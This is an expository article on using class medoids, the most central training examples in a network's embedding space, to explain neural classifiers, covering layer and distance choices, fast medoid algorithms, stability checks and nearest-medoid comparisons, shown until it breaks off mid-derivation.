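# Class medoids as examples for explaining a neural classifier, and the limits of explanation by prototype

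## What a class medoid is and what it is meant to explain

A class medoid is the member of a class with the smallest total distance to all the other members, which makes it the most central example in the class. Statisticians use medoids to summarise large collections of data. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make trained models understandable, show people the medoid of a class in the hope of conveying what a neural classifier has learned about that class.

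A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input to one of several classes. A neural classifier does this with a neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps that depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights little by little until the network correctly labels most of the examples in a labelled collection, the training set. Even if the finished network classifies very well, its builders may be unable to say how it does so, because people cannot understand the network by reading a list of its weights.

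*Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification* (Bien and Tibshirani, 2011) uses 7,291 training images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, each a 16-by-16 grid of grey pixels with a label from 0 to 9. Suppose somebody trains a network to classify these images. The network receives each image as a list of 256 numbers. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new one, and the last layer produces ten scores, one per digit. The highest score decides the label. The list produced by a given layer is the image's embedding at that layer. In the later layers, images that the network treats alike tend to have similar embeddings, so the distance between two embeddings roughly measures how alike the two images are for the network. This can differ a good deal from how alike they are pixel by pixel.

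To get the medoid of the class "7", one takes the embeddings of the 645 training images with that label, adds up the distances from each to the other 644, and keeps the image with the smallest total. In symbols, for a class $c$ with training examples $X_c$ and a distance $d$:

$$m_c = \arg\min_{x \in X_c} \sum_{y \in X_c} d(x, y)$$

Everything in the formula except $d$ comes with the data. The distance is a choice, and what counts as central depends on it.

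### Why a real example and not an average

The obvious alternative to the medoid is the mean of the class, but the mean is usually not a member of the class. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 is 6, which is not on the list, while the medoid is 3. Averaging images produces a blur. Bien and Tibshirani compared averaged digits with digits picked from the training set, and the picked ones were sharper and more varied because each was a single piece of handwriting. Averages are even less useful for some other kinds of data. If each item is an English word, Bien and Tibshirani point out, a weighted mixture of hundreds of words is of little use to anyone, and in medicine the mean describes a patient who never existed, while the medoid is an actual patient.

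In an embedding, the mean is a list of numbers with no image attached, so viewing it requires another component to turn it into a picture. The network in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) has a decoder that draws its learned vectors as digits, but the viewer then has to trust the decoder too. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, give this as a reason to prefer examples taken directly from the training data, since these don't require one model to explain another and are plausible by definition.

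Bien and Tibshirani think that letting a representative be placed anywhere, instead of requiring it to be a real example, may improve accuracy but makes it harder to interpret. They note that real examples are least representative when the data have very many dimensions, where even the best-placed example may have no close neighbours.

A prototype is an example, or part of one, that a person has chosen or a network has learned to represent a class. The medoid is the simplest prototype of this kind. Some writers instead use "prototype" to mean an average. In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026), for instance, the prototype of a class is the mean of its embeddings.

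### Why show people examples at all

The usual answer goes back to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose work in the 1970s undermined the assumption that all members of a category belong to it equally. A chair is a better example of furniture than a radio is, and people agree on such judgments to a surprising degree. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked what makes some members better examples than others. They took twenty items from each of six categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles, and had 400 students list the attributes of items. They weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, then scored each item by adding up the weights of its attributes. The scores closely matched earlier ratings of typicality, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94.

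That score is almost a medoid calculation. Adding up the weights of a chair's attributes gives the same total as counting the attributes the chair shares with each item of furniture and summing the counts. Items in a category had roughly equal numbers of attributes, so the item with the most total overlap is also approximately the one with the smallest total difference from the rest. Rosch and Mervis also had other participants rate the similarity of every pair of items, and a scaling program turned the ratings into positions in a space. The most typical items were nearest the centre, however many dimensions the space had. In a further experiment, which used fifteen pictures each of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, the score again correlated with typicality, from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars.

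There is decent evidence that people regard the central member of a category, measured by resemblance to the other members, as its best example. Two details of the same study are reasons for some care when showing medoids. First, the more typical items also resembled other categories less, whereas a medoid is computed from its own class alone, so a "7" could be central among the sevens and still look rather like a "1". Second, participants felt sure that the members of a category shared many attributes, although at most one attribute was common to all twenty members of any category. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes and the five least typical shared two, and Rosch and Mervis suspected that people think of the best examples and generalise from them. Seeing a medoid could likewise lead people to overestimate how much the members of a class have in common.

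It also doesn't follow that people classify things by comparing them with a central example. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed the main rival account, exemplar theory, in which a new item calls up memories of the individual cases most like it, and people judge it entirely from those memories, without a stored summary of the category. Typicality ratings cannot easily distinguish the two theories, because a central item also resembles many stored cases. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* describes the debate as longstanding. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, extended it from simple laboratory shapes to photographs, using more than 500,000 human judgements about 10,000 images. They represented the photographs with machine-learning methods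 and found that rich representations combined with flexible cognitive models best predicted people's choices.

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, attribute to Rosch the theory that people classify by comparing an object with a "mental centroid", and conclude that prototypes fit human reasoning and lists of important features do not. Rosch and Mervis were more cautious in 1975, saying that they were describing the structure of categories and offered no model of the mental process. Karolczak and Stefanowski have a better argument that relies less on psychology. Someone who sees the network's central example can compare it with what they expected, and a mismatch is a reason to start checking. *Overlooked and Underutilized* concedes that this works best when a person can take in a whole example at a glance. A reader can do this with a digit, but has to go through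 a table row with 500 columns value by value.

Explanation by example also draws on an older engineering tradition, case-based reasoning, in which a system solves a new problem by retrieving a similar past case and adapting its solution. Doctors have found such systems attractive because the retrieved case also serves as a justification. The closest descendant of this tradition is the nearest-neighbour explanation, which justifies the classification of an input by presenting the training examples closest to it. The two kinds of explanation match the psychological theories fairly well, in that nearest neighbours suit a person who thinks as exemplar theory describes, whereas a class medoid suits one who remembers a summary of each category.

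### From clustering to neural networks

The medoid comes from cluster analysis, which sorts unlabelled data into groups. Leonard Kaufman and Peter Rousseeuw gave the k-medoids method its name with their algorithm Partitioning Around Medoids, which they described in detail in a 1990 book. The method divides a data set into $k$ groups, each centred on one of its own members, and searches for centres that keep the total distance from members to centres small. It needs only the distances between pairs of items, so it also works on data that can't be averaged, such as protein sequences. A class medoid is the special case in which the labels already define the groups and $k$ is one within each class.

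Bien and Tibshirani applied the idea to labelled data to help an expert read a data set, so they kept examples from the regions where a class is most uniform. Earlier researchers had picked out examples mainly to build smaller and faster classifiers, and many of their methods kept borderline cases because those determine the boundary between classes. For comparison, Bien and Tibshirani also ran k-medoids on each class separately. It drew an erratic boundary where classes overlapped because, as the formula shows, it chooses the centres of one class without taking the others into account. Their own method penalises an example for lying close to members of the wrong class.

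A class medoid can be computed without a neural network, using distances between the images themselves. It depends on the network when those distances are replaced with distances between the network's embeddings of the images. Poché and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and co-workers with suggesting, for nearest neighbours, that distance be measured in the last hidden layer, just before the scores. With the same change, the medoid is the image most central to its class in the network's embedding space.

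A class medoid provides a post-hoc explanation, meaning that the network it explains is already trained and does not use the explanation itself. The alternative is to build prototypes into the classifier, so that it chooses a label by comparing the input with them. *Multimodal and Explainable Internet Meme Classification* (Thakur, Ilievski and colleagues, 2022) tests both approaches on the detection of misogynous memes. In one system, a neural classifier chose the label and a search then fetched similar memes from the training set to show the user. In the other, prototypes chose the label. With the same underlying features, the first system scored 0.701 on a standard accuracy measure and the second scored 0.648. The gap is little evidence of which examples explain better, because it arises from the examples in the first system having no part in the decision and so being unable to make it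 worse.

### What a medoid can be asked

People show a medoid to answer three different questions, and much confusion comes from evidence for one answer passing as evidence for another.

A medoid can show what the data look like without a network. If distance is measured between the images themselves, the medoid of the "7"s in the postal data is a typical handwritten "7". The result still depends heavily on the distance measure. Under a plain pixel-by-pixel measure, a bold "7" and a thin one count as far apart. Bien and Tibshirani used a measure that largely discounts the thickness and slant of a stroke, because neither affects which digit it is. Some people also put a serif on the "7" and some do not, and a single medoid can show only one of these forms.

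To show what the network has learned about a class, the medoid has to be computed from distances between the network's embeddings. If the medoid of "7" turned out to be a smudged or oddly cropped image, that would be worth knowing, and it is the sort of mismatch Karolczak and Stefanowski have in mind. But the medoid doesn't show which features put it at the centre of the class. In an example from Poché and colleagues, two objects are both red and round, and a person assumes the colour matters when the model is using the shape. A clean, ordinary "7" is also weak evidence that the network relies on the right features, since a network that relied on some accident of the scanning could still have such an image as its medoid.

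Somebody affected by a decision is most likely to ask why their input got its label, and this is the hardest of the three questions to answer with a medoid. Every input assigned to a class gets the same medoid as its illustration. A neat "7" gets the same picture as a scrawl that the network only narrowly classifies as "7" rather than "1", although the scrawl is the one that needs explaining. The scrawl's label depends on the boundary between the two classes, but the medoid, by construction, comes from the middle of one of them.

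*Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) points in passing to a deeper difficulty, which is that the network does not classify an image by comparing it with a typical example of each class. The paper gives a short proof that an ordinary convolutional network, the standard kind for images, can count as a prototype method, because its last layer holds one vector of weights per class and scores an image by how well the embedding matches each vector. But training only pushes the classes apart. Nothing in it makes the images of a class gather around the class's vector, so the vector may lie far from all of them.

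Nearest-neighbour explanations and saliency maps depend on the particular input. A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affected the classifier's output, and many methods compute it from the network's gradients. A medoid can help explain a particular decision only through a comparison, for instance that a scrawled digit lies nearer to the medoid of "7" than to the medoid of "1". This comparison describes a second, much simpler classifier that picks the class with the nearest medoid, and it explains the network's decision only as far as the two classifiers agree.

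## Finding the medoid of a class

To compute a class medoid, one must first decide which examples belong to the class, which layer's embeddings represent them, and how to measure the distance between two embeddings. Any of these decisions can change which image is the medoid. For very large classes, the choice of algorithm can also change the result, since the fastest methods rely on sampling and have a small chance of returning the wrong image.

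### Which examples belong to the class

"The class 7" can mean every image labelled 7, or every image that the network assigns to 7. The medoid of the labelled images shows how the network represents what people call sevens, including those it misclassifies. The medoid of the assigned images is the most central of the images that the network classifies as 7, which may include some ones and nines and exclude a few odd sevens. The first is the better starting point for checking whether the network has learned the category its labellers had in mind, and the second is for someone who receives the output "7" and wants to know what it usually stands for.

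The two medoids can differ more when the network makes more errors. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) reports results for small networks of the same design trained on two standard sets of images. The network classified 98 per cent of images correctly on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and 72 per cent on CIFAR10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The labelled set and the assigned set are therefore nearly the same for MNIST, and usually so are their medoids. On CIFAR10 the network assigns more than a quarter of the photographs to a class other than their labelled one, so it is worth computing both medoids. This comparison works best on images that the network did not train on, because a network often fits its training set almost perfectly, and the two sets then coincide there even if it makes many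 errors on other images.

The medoid of a narrower set is sometimes more useful than the medoid of a whole class. In *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that divides a microscope slide of tissue into many small patches and scores how much attention each patch gets. To test whether a high-scoring patch really differed from healthy tissue, they needed a healthy patch for comparison. Healthy tissue varies a good deal with staining and slide preparation, so instead of one global representative they used the medoid of the healthy patches nearest to the high-scoring patch in the network's embedding. That medoid is a sensible reference for one patch, but it doesn't represent healthy tissue as a class.

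### Which layer to take the embeddings from

The distance has to come from the model, because distances between raw pixels would give the same medoid for a well-trained network as for one with random weights.

Tan, Hooker and Wells (2016), in *Tree Space Prototypes*, applied the same idea to random forests, which classify by a vote among hundreds of decision trees. They counted two examples as similar if many of the trees sorted them into the same final branch, and picked prototypes by that measure. To test the prototypes, they classified new examples by the nearest one. On a small data set of iris flowers, six of their prototypes gave 93 per cent accuracy, against 90 per cent for nine from ordinary k-medoids. On a data set of glass fragments, their prototypes gave 47 per cent, against 56 per cent for the same number from k-medoids. So a similarity measure taken from the model does not always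 produce better prototypes, at least by this test.

Distances between examples can be measured at any layer of a neural network. The early layers of an image network respond to small local features such as edges and patches of colour, and distances there largely reflect how similar two images look on the surface. The last hidden layer is a strong candidate because the network computes its scores from that layer alone, so two images with the same embedding there get the same scores, however different they look. The argument against it is that training only pushes the classes apart, so the differences within a class, which determine the medoid, may shrink or survive more or less by accident.

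Hanawa and colleagues have the most useful measurements on this, although they tested nearest-neighbour explanations rather than medoids. To find which similarity measures pick sensible training examples to show a user, they ran three tests on six data sets (two each of images, text and tables), repeating each test ten times with 500 inputs.

One test checks whether the similarity measure depends on the network's training. It ranks the training examples by similarity to each input, once with the trained network and once with random weights, and computes the rank correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that training made no difference, so the correlation should ideally be near 0. Another test checks whether the most similar training example has the class that the network gave the input. The last test randomly merges the original classes into two large ones, trains a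 network on only those two labels, and checks whether the most similar example comes from the input's original class. For example, the most similar example to a cat should be another cat, even if the network was only trained to assign cats to group A.

The table gives results for the seven neural networks in the study. The two middle columns are average success rates, and the last column is the range of the rank correlations.

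| Measure of similarity | Same class | Same original class after merging | Correlation with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, raw input | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Euclidean, last hidden layer | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.05 to 0.62 |
| Euclidean, all hidden layers joined | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.02 to 0.79 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | 0.89 | 0.64 | −0.09 to 0.60 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers joined | 0.87 | 0.74 | −0.01 to 0.78 |
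| Cosine, gradients | 0.99 | 0.72 | −0.07 to 0.02 |

When Hanawa and colleagues joined the outputs of all the hidden layers into one vector, the rankings for MNIST correlated at almost 0.8 with those of an untrained network. The last layer alone gave 0.15 with Euclidean distance. They did not test the earlier layers separately, but the higher correlation must come from them, because they are all that the vector adds to the last layer. This is probably because a layer with random weights preserves much of the raw similarity between two images, so digits with similar pixels still have similar outputs a layer or two later.

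They count the last layer as having passed this test. That seems fair for most of the data sets, where the correlations were 0.24 or less. On Segment, a table with 19 measurements for each item, the correlation was about 0.6 for both Euclidean distance and cosine, which is a lot of agreement with an untrained network. Anyone who computes a medoid can run the same check. If the medoid image also ranks at or near the top with random weights, it was probably central before training.

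When classes were merged, the last layer's success rate at finding the same original class was 0.63, hardly better than the 0.61 for raw inputs. On CIFAR10, MobileNetV2, the largest network tested, had a rate of 0.32 with cosine in the last layer, compared with 0.71 for all layers joined. If the random split put five original classes in each group, guessing within the right group would give 0.20. So the last layer of that network had lost most of the information that distinguishes a cat from a frog, which wasn't necessary for predicting the two merged labels, while the earlier layers still had it.

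The last hidden layer is the better default for finding a medoid meant to show what the network has learned about a class, because the classifier uses that layer's embedding to make its decision. But if the class contains several quite different kinds of thing, the last layer may place them all close together, which makes the choice of the most central one rather arbitrary. Computing a second medoid from an earlier layer takes little extra computation, and if the two are different sorts of image, the viewer should see both.

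### Which distance to use

Suppose a class has nine examples and the embedding is a single number, so that the examples lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 20 and 22. Seven of them are close together and two are far away. For the example at 4, the distances to the nine are 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 16 and 18, which add up to 47. The same sum for every example, with and without squaring the distances first, comes to this:

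| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 63 | 56 | 51 | 48 | **47** | 48 | 51 | 121 | 135 |
| Total squared distance | 975 | 858 | 759 | 678 | 615 | 570 | **543** | 2055 | 2559 |

The medoid is the example at 4, whose total distance to the other examples is slightly smaller than that of its neighbours at 3 and 5. The mean is 63/9 = 7, which is outside the main group, where there is no example. If the distances are squared, the medoid is the example at 6, on the edge of the group.

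Squaring favours 6 because it is the example closest to the mean, and this holds for any data. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the embeddings, $\bar{x}$ their mean and $a$ a candidate. Writing each difference $x_i - a$ as $(x_i - \bar{x}) - (a - \bar{x})$ and multiplying out gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x_i - a\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2 - 2\,(a - \bar{x}) \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x}) + n\,\|a - \bar{x}\|^2.$$

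The differences from the mean add up to zero, so the middle term vanishes and leaves

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x_i - a\|^2 = n\,\|a - \bar{x}\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

In the example the constant is 534. The candidate at 6 is one unit from the mean and scores 9 × 1 + 534 = 543, and the candidate at 4 is three units away and scores 9 × 9 + 534 = 615. The medoid under squared Euclidean distance is thus the real example nearest to the mean, and it shares the mean's sensitivity to outliers. If the example at 22 moves out to 220, the mean rises to 29 and the medoid under squared distance becomes the example at 20, one of the two strays. The ordinary medoid stays at 4, because moving the far example adds the same 198 to the total of every other candidate and so leaves their order unchanged.

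The medoid also depends on which examples go into the set. If the network assigned the examples at 20 and 22 to another class, the set would shrink to the seven from 0 to 6 and its medoid would be 3.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for two lists that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, and people usually turn it into a distance by subtracting it from 1. (The nine examples cannot illustrate it, since positive numbers on a line all point the same way.) If $u_i$ is the embedding $x_i$ after scaling to length 1, and $u$ is a candidate scaled in the same way, the total cosine distance is

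$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - u \cdot u_i) = n - n\,(u \cdot \bar{u}),$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the mean of the scaled embeddings. So the cosine medoid is the example that points most nearly in the average direction, and it has the same connection with a mean that squared distance has. Outliers do less harm, however, because no cosine distance can exceed 2 and a stray example cannot get further and further away.

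The scaling step is essential. Meziani, Belucci and colleagues (2025) choose medoids by direction in *CoHiRF*, a method for clustering large data sets. They point out that without scaling, the vectors' lengths would dominate and the result would no longer be central in any useful sense. Hanawa and colleagues saw length dominate in the same way with nearest neighbours. When they used the plain dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results without scaling, the success rate for finding the right class in the last layer fell to an average of 0.58. They traced such failures to a few training examples with extremely long vectors, which came up as "most similar" to inputs of every class.

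Whether the distance measure should take an embedding's length into account is a matter of judgment. The network computes each class's score by multiplying the embedding by that class's weights, so doubling an embedding doubles the gaps between the scores (leaving aside any constants the network adds) and makes the network more confident without changing the label. If the embeddings of two "7"s point the same way but differ in length, the network is more confident about the longer one, and Euclidean distance reflects that difference while cosine distance ignores it.

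The measurements are little help in choosing a distance. In the last layer, Euclidean distance and cosine were within about 0.01 of each other on both tests of classes. Hanawa and colleagues also squared their Euclidean distance, which doesn't affect nearest neighbours because squaring preserves the order of distances. Squaring does change a sum of distances, as the nine examples show, so their results don't show whether to square when looking for a medoid. The argument from outliers favours plain Euclidean distance, and an author who uses a squared distance should mention it.

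Hanawa and colleagues recommended the cosine of gradients. The gradient of an example is a list with one entry for each weight in the network, showing how a small change in that weight would affect the network's error on the example. Two examples count as similar if they would push the weights in the same direction. This measure found the right class almost every time, but it has an advantage in that test because the gradient depends on the label. They show that for a simple linear classifier, the measure is the cosine of the inputs multiplied by a factor that is never negative when the two labels agree and can be negative when they differ. The candidates for the medoid of a labelled class all share one label, so this advantage mostly disappears when searching for it. On the merged classes, where the advantage gives no help, gradients did about as well as the cosine over all hidden layers.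 Gradients are also far longer lists, with 2.2 million entries for MobileNetV2.

All of these measures reflect how the network computes similarity, which may differ from how a person judges it. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) warns that users are unlikely to accept a similar case as an explanation if they cannot see why it counts as similar.

### The exact calculation

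The exact method follows the definition, but measures the distance between each pair only once and adds it to both members' totals. A class of $n$ examples has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The 645 postal sevens have 207,690 pairs, which a computer can process quickly, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the class size, so a class ten times as large takes about a hundred times as long.

Baharav and Tse (2019), in *Ultra Fast Medoid Identification via Correlated Sequential Halving*, timed the exact calculation on real data. It took 22.8 seconds for the 6,424 handwritten zeros in MNIST, using raw pixels and Euclidean distance. For 20,000 cells from a mouse brain, each described by the activity of about 28,000 genes, it took 40,574 seconds, or more than eleven hours. Most image classes are closer to the zeros than to the brain cells, so there is no reason to use a more complex method for them.

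For squared Euclidean distance and cosine, the identities above let us find the medoid without comparing every pair. We compute one mean and compare each example with it, which takes $n$ comparisons. This shortcut has little downside for cosine, because outliers have limited influence.

For plain Euclidean distance there is a partial shortcut. Newling and Fleuret (2016), in *A Sub-Quadratic Exact Medoid Algorithm*, use the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. If $T(i)$ is the total distance of an example that one has already worked out, then for any other example $j$

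$$T(j) \ge |\,T(i) - n\,d(i,j)\,|.$$

In the nine-example class, suppose the search starts with the example at 4 and finds its total of 47. The example at 20 is 16 units away, so its total must be at least 9 × 16 − 47 = 97. Since that is more than 47, 20 cannot be the medoid, and the search can skip adding up its distances. The same goes for 22. The other examples are too close to 4 to rule out this way, so they still need checking. Newling and Fleuret prove that, under mild assumptions about how the data are spread, the number of examples that need a full calculation grows only with the square root of $n$. But the bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and in their experiments with very high dimensions the method often computed about as many distances as the exact method. Bagaria, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Medoids in almost linear time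 via multi-armed bandits*, consider it useful below 20 dimensions and impractical above 50. The small image networks that Hanawa and colleagues trained have 16 numbers in their last hidden layer, but embeddings with hundreds or thousands of numbers are common.

On some data sets, any method needs on the order of $n^2$ distance measurements to find the medoid. Bagaria and colleagues describe a case in which one example has distance zero to all the others, and each of the others has a very large distance to just one or two randomly chosen partners. So many measurements are needed because a method can rule out a false candidate only by measuring its distance to one of those partners. The distances in this case violate the triangle inequality, though, and Bagaria and colleagues remark that such cases rarely arise in practice.

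### Sampling for large classes

On ordinary data, the medoid can be found much faster if a small risk of error is acceptable. We only need to know which example has the smallest total distance to the rest of the class, so we don't have to compute every total. An example's average distance to a small random sample of the class is a rough estimate of its average distance to the whole class, which is enough to eliminate most candidates.

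*BanditPAM* (Tiwari, Mayclin and colleagues, 2020) builds this into the standard k-medoids algorithm, Partitioning Around Medoids, which can pick several medoids per class. The algorithm first picks the medoid of the whole set.

1. Every example starts as a candidate. Draw 100 reference examples at random and measure the distance from each candidate to each of them.
2. For each candidate, compute the average of its distances so far and put a margin of error around it. The margin is wider if that candidate's distances vary a lot, and it narrows as the sample grows.
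3. Remove every candidate whose average, even at the bottom of its margin, is higher than the best candidate's average at the top of its margin.
4. Draw another 100 reference examples for the remaining candidates and repeat, until only one candidate is left. If the number of draws reaches the size of the class and several candidates are still in the running, compute their totals exactly.

The name comes from the "multi-armed bandit", a problem in which a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts tries to find the best one in as few pulls as possible. Here each candidate is a machine and each distance calculation is a pull. Tiwari and colleagues prove that the number of distance calculations grows roughly like $n \log n$ instead of $n^2$, provided that extreme distances are rare and not too many candidates are almost as good as the best one. In experiments searching for several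 medoids at once, their algorithm gave the same results as the standard one with up to 200 times fewer distance calculations. On all 70,000 MNIST images it ran four times as fast as the best earlier implementation, and a successor, *BanditPAM++* (2023), is in some cases more than ten times faster still.

For finding a single medoid, Baharav and Tse improve on this by comparing the candidates with the same random reference examples. When each candidate has its own reference examples, the comparison depends heavily on luck. In the nine-example class, the candidate at 4 might be compared with the example at 22, a distance of 18, and the candidate at 6 with the example at 5, a distance of 1, which makes 6 look far better. If both are compared with the example at 22, the distances are 18 and 16, and the misleading gap is only 2. With a shared reference, the gap can never be larger than the distance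 between the two candidates.

Their method therefore works in rounds. Each round compares all remaining candidates with the same random reference examples and discards the half with the higher average distances. The next round has half as many candidates, so it can use about twice as many references for each. They found that about 48 distances per image were enough for the MNIST zeros. With that number, their formula discards half of the zeros in the first round after comparing each with only three or four others. By the last round, only two candidates remain, and the method can compare both with the whole class.

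This took 1.46 seconds for the zeros, against 22.8 for the exact calculation, and found the true medoid in all 1,000 trials. For the 20,000 brain cells, the time fell from more than eleven hours to 10.9 seconds. Older sampling methods did much worse on the zeros. One that gives every candidate the same 1,000 random comparisons took 65.7 seconds and chose the wrong image in 65 per cent of trials. The method of Bagaria and colleagues needed only 91 distances per image but took 151 seconds, over six times as long as the exact calculation, because it also takes time to update the margins of error after each distance. The number of distances saved, which papers on this subject often report, is therefore an unreliable guide to the time saved.

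Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a given class needs. Baharav and Tse suggest starting with three distances per example and doubling the budget until two consecutive runs return the same answer. Two runs are very unlikely to agree on a wrong example, because the true medoid is the most likely result even when the budget is too small.

### Ties and near-ties

Two examples can have the same total. If we remove the example at 22 from the nine, the examples at 3 and 4 both have a total of 29. A class with two members always ends in a tie, and so does one whose medoid appears twice in the data. Baharav and Tse consider exact ties almost impossible in real data that isn't deliberately constructed to cause problems, and embeddings with many decimal places support this, except when there are duplicates. Any fixed rule for breaking ties is acceptable if the author reports it.

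Near-ties are much more common and matter more. In the nine-example class, the medoid's total distance is 47 and the runner-up's is 48, but a viewer shown only the medoid cannot tell that the totals were so close. Examples 3 and 4 are similar on the line, but in high dimensions near-tied examples often have little in common. Baharav and Tse plotted the distance between the medoid and the other examples in their data, and hardly any example was close to it, even among those with almost the same total.

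This is part of a general problem that statisticians call distance concentration, in which the distances between pairs of points tend to become nearly equal when the number of dimensions is large. A squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per dimension. If the terms are independent and similar in size, the sum grows in proportion to the number of dimensions $p$, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{p}$, so the variation becomes small relative to the sum. For points with independent, bell-shaped coordinates, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two points is $\sqrt{2/p}$ times its average. The standard deviation equals the average in 2 dimensions, but is a tenth of it in 200 and a hundredth of it in 20,000. Bagaria and colleagues found something like this in the brain cells, where the distances from a given cell had a standard deviation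 of around 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 2.

In a class of 1,000 points with this bell-shaped distribution in 2 dimensions, the medoid's distance from the mean will be about 3 per cent of a typical point's. In 200 dimensions it will be about 85 per cent, so no example is near the mean and the medoid is only slightly closer to it than the rest.

Real embeddings suffer less from this problem because their coordinates are far from independent. An embedding of 2,000 numbers may vary mainly along a few dozen directions, which largely determine the distances. We can check whether a class has a real centre by comparing the medoid's average distance to the other members with the typical member's average distance. If the medoid's average is 60 per cent of the typical value, the medoid lies near a real centre. If it is 97 per cent, the medoid is barely more central than other members, and it would be more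 honest to show the five or ten examples with the lowest average distances than to pick one.

### Checking stability by resampling and retraining

A class medoid is one image out of hundreds or thousands, so before reading much into it, one should check whether a slightly different data set would have given a different medoid. The usual method is the bootstrap, which involves drawing $n$ examples at random from the class with replacement, computing the medoid of the draw, and repeating this several hundred times.

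For the nine examples, the binomial distribution gives each one's exact chance of being the medoid, because the medoid of nine numbers is the fifth in order of size. The example at 4 remains the medoid in only 27 per cent of draws. The examples at 3 and 5 are each the medoid in 22 per cent, so the medoid is one of the middle three in 71 per cent of draws. It is one of the two strays in about 3 per cent.

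The share of draws with an identical winner, only 27 per cent here, is too strict a measure, because 3, 4 and 5 are practically the same example and a viewer would probably draw the same conclusion from any of them. In a class of thousands, this share will nearly always be low. It is more informative to compare the distance between winners with the typical distance within the class, or to put the ten most frequent winners side by side and see whether they show the same sort of thing. If half are sevens with a crossbar and half are sevens without, it was almost a matter of chance which style the single medoid showed.

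Resampling does not change the network. But training starts from random weights and usually goes through the examples in random order, so a second run on the same data gives a different network, often with nearly the same accuracy. To see whether the medoid depends on the training run, one can train the network several times and compute the medoid in each. Comparing the embeddings of two networks number by number is meaningless, because the tenth number in one has no connection with the tenth in the other. Medoids can still be compared, because each is an image that one can look up in both networks.

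Requiring both networks to have the same medoid is again too strict. A better test takes the medoid from the first network, sorts the class by total distance in the second, and checks where that image ranks. An image that ranks in the most central 1 per cent every time reflects something that this kind of network reliably learns from these data. If the image drops to the middle of the list, its selection was an accident of a single training run. It may still describe that one network correctly, which is enough if that is the network in use.

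The random weights from the test by Hanawa and colleagues give a useful baseline for the medoid's stability. If the medoid ranks just as high in untrained networks, its stability comes from the images rather than from anything the networks learned.

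## Explaining one decision by comparing it with class medoids

Suppose a network trained on the postal digits labels a scrawl "7". To explain the label with medoids, one takes the scrawl's embedding at the layer that supplied the medoids and measures its distance to the medoid of each class. The explanation shows pictures of the medoid of "7" and the medoid of the runner-up, the class with the network's second-highest score, each with its distance from the scrawl. If the runner-up is "1" and the distances are 8.1 and 8.9, the scrawl is a little closer to the medoid of "7" than to the medoid of "1".

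For inputs labelled "7", only the second picture can vary, and ten classes allow only 90 possible pairings, however many inputs there are. Almost all the information specific to the scrawl is therefore in the two distances, and without them the viewer learns little more than the names of two classes.

A distance of 8.1 means little without a scale. One option is to compare it with how far other sevens are from their medoid. If only 4 per cent of them are more than 8 away, the scrawl is an unusual "7". Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, use a different scale for images from inside the gut. They divide the distance to each prototype by the sum of the distances to all prototypes, turn the results into evidence for each class, and report the difference between two classes as a number from −1 to 1. In their system, this number also determines the label.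 An ordinary network doesn't use the medoids to choose a label, so the distances can contradict its decision.

The distances also don't show which features make the input resemble a medoid. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Alike Parts*, try to identify such features for tabular data. They score how much each feature mattered to the model's output for the input and for its nearest prototype, multiply the two scores, and highlight the features whose product is above average. For an apple described by seven measurements, the method highlighted size, sweetness and ripeness. They have not yet tested whether the highlighting helps people understand the model.

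### When the comparison agrees with the network

The nearest-medoid rule is the simple classifier that this comparison implies. Let $h$ be the input's embedding, and $a$ and $b$ the medoids of classes A and B. The rule picks A when $\|h-a\|^2 < \|h-b\|^2$. (Squaring doesn't change which of two distances is smaller.) Multiplying out gives

$$\|h\|^2 - 2\,h \cdot a + \|a\|^2 < \|h\|^2 - 2\,h \cdot b + \|b\|^2.$$

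The term $\|h\|^2$ cancels, so the rule picks A when

$$2\,h \cdot (a-b) > \|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2.$$

This is linear in $h$, so the boundary between the classes is flat. In two dimensions, it is the perpendicular bisector of the segment between the medoids.

The network's last layer also has a flat boundary between any two classes, but it comes from the network's own weights. The layer gives class A the score $w_A \cdot h + \beta_A$, where $w_A$ is a list of weights and $\beta_A$ a constant, and scores B in the same way. It prefers A when

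$$(w_A - w_B) \cdot h > \beta_B - \beta_A.$$

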